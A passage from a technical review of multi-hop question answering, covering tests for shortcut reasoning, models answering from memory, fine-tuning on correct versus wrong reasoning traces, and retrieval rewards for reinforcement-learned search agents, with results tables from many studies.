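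Trivedi and colleagues instead test whether a model can detect missing evidence. They pair each question with three texts that have the same number of paragraphs. Two texts each lack one supporting paragraph, and the third has both but lacks an irrelevant one. The model must judge whether each text is sufficient to answer the question. If it gets any of the three wrong, it scores zero for the question. Otherwise, it receives its normal score on the text with both supporting paragraphs.

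In the Cold War example, a model that looks only for a country's independence behaves the same way whether or not the text dates the Cold War. It may use the start of another war, in 1950, as the missing fact. A model that compares the years would detect the mismatch.

The change made disconnected reasoning much less effective. An XLNet model trained specifically to use such reasoning could reach an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original task but only 40.7 on the new one, which is still substantial for a model that never receives the complete evidence.

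The researchers tested how much of the drop might come from the stricter scoring, which requires a model to be right three times. They made three copies of each text, each lacking a different irrelevant paragraph, and required correct outputs on all of them. XLNet's score barely fell. People who examined 115 questions for the researchers found only two in which a randomly chosen irrelevant paragraph could replace a supporting one. The researchers estimated that such replacements would lower a person's exact-match score by about 6 points, whereas the model's score fell by about 18.

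#### Training on incomplete evidence

Later researchers tried to discourage shortcuts during training. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (2021), Lee, Hwang and colleagues created texts that contain the answer but not all the evidence for it. They trained one set of output layers to learn the shortcuts by answering from these texts, and trained the main output layers to differ from that set. They also trained the model on likely evidence, which they identified without human evidence labels by adding and removing sentences and measuring the change in the model's confidence.

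The resulting model scored only 32.6 F1 when it read single paragraphs, compared with 68.7 for a model trained on single paragraphs. The low score is a good sign, because one paragraph shouldn't be enough to answer the questions. Lee and colleagues also collected 1,653 questions that the single-paragraph model had failed completely. On these, the single-paragraph model scored 30.1 F1 when it read pairs of paragraphs, and the full new method scored 44.6.

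Evidence training accounts for only 3.8 points of that 14.5-point gain, since the new model scored 40.8 without it on the questions chosen to defeat shortcuts. The training also added 3.8 points on the full HotpotQA development set, a larger gain than most of the evidence losses discussed earlier produced.

In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) used a training objective that combines the prediction from the intact text with predictions from damaged versions of it. In one version they replaced all the paragraphs but one with paragraphs from other questions, and in another they scrambled some of the words in that one paragraph. The predictions from the damaged versions are meant to account for what shortcuts can explain, so that the prediction from the intact text relies more on combining facts. The final answer comes only from the intact-text prediction.

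| Reader | Answer F1, full text | Answer F1, split text | Supporting-sentence F1, split text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

A lower score on the split text means less disconnected reasoning. BERT improved considerably on evidence, while its ordinary answer score barely changed. But its answer score on split texts fell by only 2 points, and DFGN's rose by almost 4. So reducing shortcuts in evidence prediction doesn't necessarily reduce them in answering.

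A change in evidence F1 on split texts may reflect how many paragraphs or sentences a reader returns, as well as how it finds them. Before the new training, BERT scored 73.9 on supporting paragraphs by F1 but only 17.3 by exact match. Suppose a reader has learned always to return two paragraphs. On each incomplete text, it returns the remaining supporting paragraph and a wrong one, so the combined list has two right paragraphs out of three or four. Its F1 is then 0.80 or 0.67, although it never detected that a paragraph was missing.

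### Answering from memory

Trivedi and colleagues note that their split test can wrongly penalize a model that learned a supporting fact in training. For example, a model might have learned that the Cold War began in 1947 and use that year to identify India. This is the intended reasoning, but the test would count it as disconnected because the model didn't need the sentence that gives the year. They expect their sufficiency task to reduce this problem, since a model that connects facts should predict more accurately whether a text is complete.

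The problem is much larger with current language models, which can answer many multi-hop questions without any text. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini only the questions, and its answers exactly matched the reference answers for 29.4% of HotpotQA questions, 23.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 13.1% of MuSiQue questions. GPT-5 reached 25.0% on MuSiQue, which was intended to require the text.

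Kim and colleagues' system breaks a question into smaller ones when the retrieved passages don't answer it. When GPT-5 wrote the search queries, it frequently filled in connecting people, places or things from memory that the search had never returned. A later search can then succeed even though an earlier one failed, and the system can answer correctly with part of the evidence missing. Kim and colleagues conclude that answer accuracy is a weaker measure of retrieval when the model is stronger, so they used GPT-4o-mini for their main comparisons. Memory seems to have mattered little with that model. On 634 MuSiQue questions with reliable annotations, requiring a supporting document for every answer left exact match almost unchanged (47.5% without the requirement, 47.6% with it).

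Better evidence also helps less when a model can already answer from memory. *NanoKnow (2026)* reports that, on single-step questions, larger models answered more from memory and gained less from a supplied passage.

#### The same questions with invented names

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model remembers from what it reads, with two versions of the same collection of documents. One uses real names and the other invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent. The facts connect in the same way in both, and each of the 1,200 multi-hop questions is written for both versions. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much it gains from knowing the real names.

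| Text available to the model | Advantage from real names, in F1 |
|---|---|
| None | About 20 points (about 20 against almost 0) |
| Results of one search | Wider by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Results of searches alternating with reasoning | Narrower by 5.2 and 10.3 points than with no text |
| All the necessary documents, plus distractors | None, or a small disadvantage |

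In the last row, where the evidence was complete, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so they weren't relying on memory. Gu and colleagues infer that much of the advantage of real names in the middle rows comes from retrieval, because the search step, which also uses a language model, found less of the evidence when the names were invented. They suggest that remembered facts can even distract a model from the text.

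But this doesn't rule out disconnected reasoning. The invented names keep their types, so a city's name still sounds like one. If the supplied documents mention only one city, a model can pick it equally well in both versions. To detect that, someone would have to run the split test or the sufficiency test on the invented documents.

#### Combining remembered facts

A model that has memorized two facts may still fail to combine them to answer a question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts? (2024)* tested this with two-step questions and no supporting text. It excluded cases where a model might have learned a direct association between the start and end of the chain of facts, because names that often occur together can give away an answer. Success varied greatly with the type of question, and models did far better when they wrote out the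 steps than when they answered at once.

The survey *Opening the Black Box (2026)* describes evidence of such associations inside models, in neurons that link the first and last names in a chain without using the one in between. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* reviews the opposite failure, in which a model identifies the connecting name internally but its later layers often don't use it.

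Some recent benchmarks let evaluators check each step. *Omanic (2026)* provides 967 four-step questions, each annotated with four sub-questions and their answers. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink (2025)* compares a model's steps with the annotated ones and puts right answers reached through correct but incomplete steps in a separate "shortcut" category. The model may have used the full chain for some of these answers, since it can use a remembered fact without writing it down.

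## Training language models on correct and incorrect reasoning

A language model that writes its reasoning before its answer can use the reasoning when it answers. Developers often teach small models to do this by fine-tuning them on examples that each contain a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. For each example, the training loss is

L = −Σ log p(next token | the question and all earlier tokens)

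with the sum taken over the trace and the answer. The traces often come from a larger model, called the teacher, and the process is then called distillation.

If a model answers more accurately after training on reasoning traces, the reasoning may have helped, but so may the extra text or the fixed format. A cleaner test trains one model on correct traces and another on wrong traces that still end in right answers. The questions, answers and format are the same, so only the content of the traces differs. If that content matters, the model trained on wrong traces should answer less accurately. However, wrong traces with right answers also teach a model to ignore what it has written. If accuracy doesn't fall, the test shows only that a model can do as well without correct traces, and a model trained on correct traces may still use them.

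### Wrong facts followed by right answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran this test on three datasets. CoTemp QA asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real Bing search queries, and bAbI uses short artificial stories to test simple deductions.

A program can't easily check free-form reasoning, so the researchers used rules to build each trace from two steps, one naming the question type and one quoting the relevant facts. One CoTemp QA question lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan's career and asks where else Hasratyan worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace gives the question type as "during" and quotes the fact that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the wrong traces, the researchers substituted another question type and another fact but kept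 the right answer. After training on the wrong traces, Llama-3.2-1B gave the question type as "overlap" and quoted a job at an air force college in 1959, but still correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

The main experiment compared four conditions for each of two small models. The researchers later repeated the three training conditions on CoTemp QA with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives answer accuracy in percent.

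| Dataset | Model | No fine-tuning | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
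| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B's answer accuracy was 11 points higher after training on wrong traces than after training on correct ones. However, it quoted the right facts more often after training on correct traces (79.0% against 56.9%). Those facts contain the answer, so if the model trained on correct traces had relied on them, it should have answered about 79% of the questions correctly. It answered 52.9% correctly, so in at least 26% of cases it quoted the right facts but got the answer wrong. Some of those answers were partly right, since a question can have several answers. Measured by F1, which gives partial credit, the gap between training on wrong and correct traces shrinks to 5.9 points.

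The other rows give less support to the idea that content is irrelevant. Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons. On bAbI, the advantage of wrong traces for Qwen3-1.7B is three questions out of 376. The result for the 8B model reverses the order found for the two smaller models on the same dataset, although Bhambri and colleagues describe it as confirming their findings. A more consistent pattern is that correct traces rarely beat training on answers alone. They did so only on MARCO, where the margin for one of the two models was just 0.3 points.

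It's also unclear how wrong the wrong traces were. A model trained only on wrong facts should almost never quote the right ones, and this was true of both models on bAbI. But after training on wrong traces, Llama-3.2-1B scored 73.6% for quoting the right facts on CoTemp QA, and both models scored higher on that step on MARCO than they did after training on correct traces. The scoring may give credit for partial overlap, or many of the wrong traces may have contained useful evidence. If the traces did contain useful evidence, the experiment understates how much their content matters.

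Bhambri and colleagues also used a chi-square test to check whether right traces and right answers tended to occur together in the models trained on wrong traces. The statistics were 0.34 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.93 for Llama-3.2-1B, both below the 3.84 needed for significance, and they concluded that traces and answers are independent. But a non-significant result means only that the data didn't rule out independence, and 2.93 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. With 950 questions, the size of the CoTemp QA test set, right traces for half of them, and accuracy near 50%, the test would miss a real 6-point gap in accuracy between questions with right and wrong traces about half the time. The test also leaves out the models trained on correct traces, whose answers would be more likely to depend on their traces.

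### How people rated the traces

For CoTemp QA, the same paper compared the rule-built traces with three other kinds. One was the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. The other two were summaries and after-the-fact explanations of that reasoning, both written by GPT-4o-mini. Training on the R1 traces gave the highest answer accuracy for every model tested except Qwen3-8B, and training on the rule-built traces generally gave the lowest.

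The researchers then recruited 100 people online and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace for the same five questions and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Consistent with the facts supplied | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
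| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The traces that worked best for training models were therefore the ones people found hardest to follow. Length probably accounts for much of this, because the additional reasoning in a longer trace may both help a model and tire a reader. A rule-built trace is a sentence or two, while in an R1 trace the model goes through every job on a list and debates whether to give one answer or two.

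Participants rated the rule-built traces highly as explanations of the model's conclusion, but these ratings measure plausibility, and the training experiment showed that a model can quote the right fact and then answer something else. The sample was also narrow, with five questions from one dataset, and participants did not have to use the traces to catch a wrong answer.

### When writing the reasoning lowers accuracy

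Datasets other than CoTemp QA also gain nothing from traces. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with and without rationales on 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18.

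To test whether the content of the rationales caused the harm, they replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length. The harm disappeared, so the extra text and the format were not the cause. They also examined 100 questions that the model got wrong after training with rationales but right after training on answers alone. In 75 cases, the reasoning was wrong or missed the point. For example, the model reasoned that a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference concerned a company's decisions, and classified it as business instead of science and technology. The rationale only restated the question in 23 cases, and the answer contradicted the reasoning in only 2.

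In most of these failures, the model followed its rationale to the wrong answer. Schuff and colleagues' Select & Forget lost accuracy in a similar way when it had to answer from an imperfect selection of evidence. A rationale helps if its steps make the problem easier, but does harm if the model could have recognised the answer directly and instead makes a mistake in its reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues found larger gains on harder tasks and fitted a line to the relationship. Their printed equation has a plus sign that would imply gains of over 100 percentage points. With a minus sign, it becomes

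change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without rationales.

Under this equation, rationales stop helping once a model trained on answers alone reaches about 84% accuracy. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points.

Rationales had a better effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.30.

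Training with rationales reduced the average gap on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvements, the gap fell from 0.51 to 0.06. A model trained to answer immediately probably repeats the same answer almost every time, right or wrong, while a model that writes out its reasoning varies it and so gives more conflicting answers when it is unsure. Changes in calibration and accuracy were closely correlated (0.97), and calibration tended to worsen on the datasets where accuracy fell most. Developers therefore can't count on rationales to make a model's confidence more reliable where they make its answers worse.

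### Better answers with worse reasoning

Training on traces can also improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,356 traces that a DeepSeek model wrote for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy on 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3% for a single response, and from 74.7% to 84.1% for the most common answer among 64 responses.

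Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each reasoning step for factual errors. The share of erroneous steps rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after, although the teacher's rate was 17.3%. In one question about the kidneys, the model chose the right option both times, but after training its reasoning confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

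On the 784 questions where the model chose the right option both before and after training, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The published counts show how the average response to these questions changed.

| Steps per response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Erroneous | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Judged uncertain | 0.8 | 0.6 |

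The number of erroneous steps rose by about 28%. The error rate rose by much more because the new traces were shorter, with far fewer correct steps. A reader would see about one more error for every two responses, which is bad in a medical explanation but less dramatic than it sounds in percentages.

The direction of the result is well supported. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and both found that the share of erroneous steps rose by about 13 points (22.8% to 35.8% for one, 23.7% to 36.6% for the other). They gave the same label to 81.6% of the steps. The increase persisted when the researchers hid the right answer from the judge (28.8% to 46.2%) and when other language models did the judging. The exact rates are less certain, because the judges differed widely and a step counts as erroneous if any of its claims is wrong.

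Answers could improve even if the medical claims in the reasoning trace became less accurate, because choosing an option tests very little of the reasoning. In the 64-response vote, training turned 159 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong. In 123 of the 159 cases, the right option had already been the model's second most common answer, so a modest shift between options was enough to change the result.

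The two scores sometimes improve together. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and step errors fell slightly. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the medical questions rose from only 48.6% to 67.6%, and its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest for a model that can imitate an expert's manner but doesn't know enough to get the details right.

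### Where better traces raised accuracy

Better traces have improved answers in several recent experiments, mostly on problems that the model has to solve in steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Kambhampati, with the CoTemp QA study, used artificial maths problems with traces that a program can check step by step. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on both these lengths and longer ones. Every training example had the right answer.

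| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Correct, first 21% of the text scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Correct, first 29% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

A model trained on traces from unrelated problems still got 82% right in the first column. This is weaker evidence that content doesn't matter than it appears, because most of the correct answers were to short problems and the model did worse than one that wrote no trace. On problems with 20 operations, it was barely better than always answering zero, which scores about 15%. CoTemp QA resembles the short problems because the model usually needs only one or two facts from the text.

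Traces did not have to be fully valid to be useful. When the first 21% of each trace was scrambled, none passed the checker, yet accuracy was as high as with clean traces. Even for the model trained on correct traces, 31.6% of right answers on problems with 23 operations came with an invalid trace.

School maths problems written by people give a similar result. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic errors into the training examples for a model with one billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with no corrupted examples to 13.8% when all were corrupted, though that average includes training examples with wrong final answers. Wrong reasoning traces with right answers did the least damage, and correct traces with wrong answers did the most. Later reinforcement learning raised accuracy to about 60%, however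 corrupted the traces had been.

#### Right answers that hide a bad trace

Developers commonly train models on any reasoning trace that reaches the right answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, show why that can fail. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 maths problems, once from the problem alone and once with the answer shown and an instruction to reach it. They kept only traces with the right answer and trained a copy of the model on each set.

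On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1%, while the copy trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Traces written towards a known answer tended to state the answer early and then justify it, which doesn't help a model find an answer it hasn't seen. When the researchers still showed the answer but told the model to derive it before stating it, the MATH-500 score rose to 90.7%. They found no drop in scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, which don't require the model to derive anything.

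The better traces only kept the model's score from falling, though, as it had been 95.2% before any of this training. The medical experiment had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the teacher had seen the answer for 4.3% of its traces. Leaving those traces out cut the rise in step errors by about a quarter.

#### Traces for multi-hop questions

The clearest gain in question answering itself comes from Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*. Their method, ReDiST, works as follows:

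1. The model that is to be trained, the student, makes four attempts at each question.
2. A second model revises the most promising attempt using the supplied passages. If the attempt's answer was wrong, the second model also receives the right one.
3. An untrained copy of the student reads each candidate trace with the question and passages. ReDiST keeps the trace that makes the right answer most probable, provided that the copy actually gives that answer.

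They trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue questions and tested it on MuSiQue and two other datasets. The scores are exact match in percent.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| The student's own traces, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| ReDiST traces | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Training on the ReDiST traces beat training on answers alone by only 2.2 points on MuSiQue, which could be due to chance with 1,000 test questions, but by 20.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. An experiment that tests a model only on the kind of question it trained on, as the CoTemp QA study did, could miss most of this benefit. The unedited traces also ended in right answers, but training on them gave far worse results on MuSiQue than training on answers alone.

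Correct content probably explains only part of ReDiST's success. When the second model wrote new traces from the same passages without seeing the student's attempt, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 48.3%. A student may learn more from a corrected version of its own reasoning than from an unfamiliar derivation. *Shape of Thought* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that model-written traces with wrong final answers sometimes trained a model better than human-written ones. Li and colleagues also note that a trace can lead the reader to the right answer even when not every step is correct.

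To separate the effect of learning to write a trace from that of having one in the training text, the researchers also trained the student on the same ReDiST traces but calculated the loss on the answers alone, so it was no longer trained to produce the reasoning. Its MuSiQue score barely changed (57.3%), but its 2WikiMultiHopQA score dropped to 41.7%, ten points lower than before any training.

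## Rewarding good retrieval when training search agents

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning and search queries until it has enough information to answer. In an example from *InfoAgent* (2025), the paper's agent had to find the first team of a baseball pitcher born in the 1930s in a Virginia county that was renamed in 1920. Its first search identified the county as Arlington. Three searches for the pitcher failed before a fourth found Bill Dailey, whose Wikipedia page gave the answer, the Cleveland Indians.

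Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as learning by trial and error. The agent attempts a question and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely.

### A reward for the answer and a reward for the evidence

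The simplest reward depends only on the final answer:

R_answer = 1 if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

A developer who also wants to encourage good searches can add a second term:

R = R_answer + λ × R_retrieval

R_retrieval might be the share of annotated documents that the agent found, or 1 if the reference answer appears in the retrieved text. The weight λ sets how much retrieval counts.

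Rewarding retrieval is meant to let the agent learn from attempts that end in a wrong answer. Suppose it finds Dailey's page on one attempt but misreads it, and never gets beyond Arlington on another. The answer reward is 0 both times, although the first attempt was much better.

This matters especially for GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the model attempts each question several times. GRPO compares each attempt with the others:

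advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If all five attempts at a question fail, rewarding only the answers gives every attempt an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that groups with identical outcomes are fairly common. Suppose two of the five attempts found the right documents and λ is 0.1. The rewards are then 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.1 for the two better attempts and −0.7 for the rest. A λ of 0.5 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ when all the answers score the same.

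### Bonuses that did not improve answers

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a retrieval bonus on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agent received a bonus of 0.1 only when its answer was wrong, it had used the required format, and the retrieved text contained the reference answer. This was added to a larger reward for correct format (0.2 for the 3B model and 0.4 for the 7B model). They trained the models with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. The table shows the average exact match over seven datasets, in percent.

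| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The bonus lowered the average in three of the four cases and barely raised it in the fourth. When the researchers tried several weights for the bonus with the 7B model and PPO, larger weights gave worse results.

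Jin and colleagues' explanation is that the answer reward already teaches good searching, because an agent that finds relevant text is more likely to answer correctly. They add that the bonus may push the agent away from search strategies it would otherwise have learned. The check is also crude. In the Dailey example, any page that mentions the Cleveland Indians would earn the bonus, but finding the right county or pitcher would not.

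*InfoAgent* reports a similar result with a better check. Each of its training questions came with a list of the people, places and things that an agent must find, and failed attempts earned a bonus based on the share the agent found. With the bonus weighted at 0.9, the average training reward was about 0.2 higher than without it, but accuracy did not improve. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, was 15.3% with no bonus, 15.1% with a weight of 0.5 and 14.5% with a weight of 0.9.

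An agent can even get better at retrieval while its answers get much worse. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B agent with a two-stage method called DeSA. The first stage rewarded only retrieval of the reference answer, and the second rewarded only a correct final answer. They compared DeSA with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the answer.

| Training | Answer appears in retrieved text | Exact match |
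|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the retrieval stage | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after both stages | 64.5% | 40.3% |

When Wang and colleagues extended the first stage, retrieval kept improving, but exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then collapsed. The reward no longer depended on the answer. Starting the second stage after the collapse made that stage slower and less stable.

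The final result still suggests that an answer reward alone does not teach an agent all the searching it needs. Agents trained with Search-R1 skipped the search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one in 23.4% of attempts, compared with 7.0% for DeSA. Average exact match, with the seven datasets weighted equally, was 33.6% for Search-R1, 35.0% when one reward combined retrieval and answers, and 36.3% for DeSA's two-stage training.

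### Rewarding better queries

Some later methods reward the quality of individual queries. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) shows how much a query's wording can matter. An agent that searched for the birth date of "Kevin McCarthy" found information about the politician, while one that added the word "actor" found the right man.

SmartSearch counts a query as good if it retrieves mostly new documents and a language model, given the reference answer, judges that the query was necessary and retrieved the intended information. Each poor query slightly reduces the reward for a right answer, and each good query slightly increases the reward for a wrong one.

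The full system reached an average exact match of 37.5% on four multi-hop datasets, compared with 24.5% for Search-R1. But it had already reached 33.5% before any reinforcement learning, after training on selected examples and on comparisons between better and worse attempts. Wen and colleagues then compared four versions of the reinforcement learning stage, two of which also rewrote poor queries during training and let the agent continue from the new ones.

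| Reinforcement learning stage | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.8% |
| With the query reward | 35.8% |
| With rewritten queries | 35.1% |
| With both | 37.5% |

The query reward therefore added 1.0 point by itself and 2.4 points when combined with rewriting, a small part of the 13-point lead over Search-R1. Judging queries was at least as useful for choosing examples for the first stage. Training only on correct attempts with good queries used 60% as much data as training on all correct attempts, but scored 31.7% rather than 28.7%.

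*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) encourages the agent to split a question into smaller ones. Even when the final answer is wrong, the agent can earn a reward if the retrieved documents are close in meaning to each sub-question, and if the sub-questions together cover the original without overlapping. A program measures both by comparing vectors, so the method needs no annotated evidence.

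SubSearch beat its Search-R1 baseline on all seven datasets. The baseline scores are the same as those of Jin and colleagues' 3B model trained with GRPO on the answer reward alone. They also trained another version of that model with an added reward for correct format, which SubSearch uses too. These are the exact-match scores on the multi-hop datasets, in percent.

| Training of the 3B model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
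|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only (Jin and colleagues) | 29.7 | 27.4 | 6.6 | 12.8 |
| Answer and format rewards (Jin and colleagues) | 37.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 | 30.7 |
| Splitting questions, answer reward (SubSearch) | 30.2 | 33.4 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| Full SubSearch | 36.2 | 35.1 | 10.1 | 26.3 |

A simple format reward beat SubSearch on all four. This model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it first had to learn how to call the search tool, and the format reward directly trained it to do that. Much of SubSearch's gain may also come from learning to call the tool. When Petcu and colleagues compared rewards, the sub-question rewards improved results on HotpotQA but worsened them on Natural Questions, where most questions take a single step.

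### How much depends on the set-up

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared Search-R1 with three more elaborate methods, using the same code and the same 9,000 training questions. GiGPO compares individual steps that different attempts took from similar situations. IGPO rewards each search for raising the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Tree-GRPO branches an attempt partway through and compares the branches. All three methods are designed to reward each step more precisely, though none directly rewards finding annotated documents.

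Search requests used either simple tags or Hermes, a format familiar to the instruction-trained models. The table shows the average exact match, in percent, over five datasets.

| Model and search format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
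| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Search-R1 had the best average in three of the five settings. Changing only the search format moved its score with Qwen3-8B by 7 points, more than the difference between the best and worst methods in either format. A new method can easily look better than Search-R1 if Search-R1 runs in an unfavourable format.

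The document collection also mattered, as agents trained on an incomplete one scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained on a repaired one. The version of Wikipedia that most of these studies use lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, probably from memory in many cases, including 866 that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Training then reinforced whatever searches accompanied the lucky guesses.

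Zhao and colleagues also found that each GiGPO search retrieved 49.6% of the annotated documents on average, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1, but the two agents' answers were about equally accurate (63.5% and 64.0%). One reason may be that GiGPO searched less often and retrieved more documents it had already seen, so its better queries helped less than expected from the difference in recall.

An untrained model given Search-R1's search history wrote queries that found 41.7% of the documents, more than Search-R1's own queries did. Training with the answer reward had therefore not taught the agent to write queries with higher recall, although Jin and colleagues' explanation might lead us to expect that it would. The training did teach the agent to avoid repetition, since 4.2% of the documents it retrieved had come up earlier, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

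### Crediting the search that found the evidence

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of when a retrieval reward helps. They generated 14,000 training questions with annotated sub-questions and supporting passages, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under several rewards.

One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. An agent found a passage identifying the king as Naratheinkha and another placing Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but no evidence that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. If the reward is coverage, the share of sub-questions with evidence, this attempt gets 2/3. Under a stricter version it gets only 1/3, because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has established who the father was. A third reward depends only on whether the retrieved text contains the final answer.

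Huang and colleagues added each reward in two ways. The first adds a bonus to the score of the whole attempt. The second leaves that score unchanged and credits only the words of the query that brought in new evidence, relative to the same-numbered search in other attempts. As a control, they shuffled this credit among attempts at the same question. With the answer reward alone, average F1 over seven datasets was 51.3.

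| What earns the reward | Bonus for the whole attempt | Credit for the search | Shuffled credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Coverage, earlier steps first | 52.8 | 53.0 | – |
| Answer appears in the text | 52.7 | 53.5 | 50.4 |

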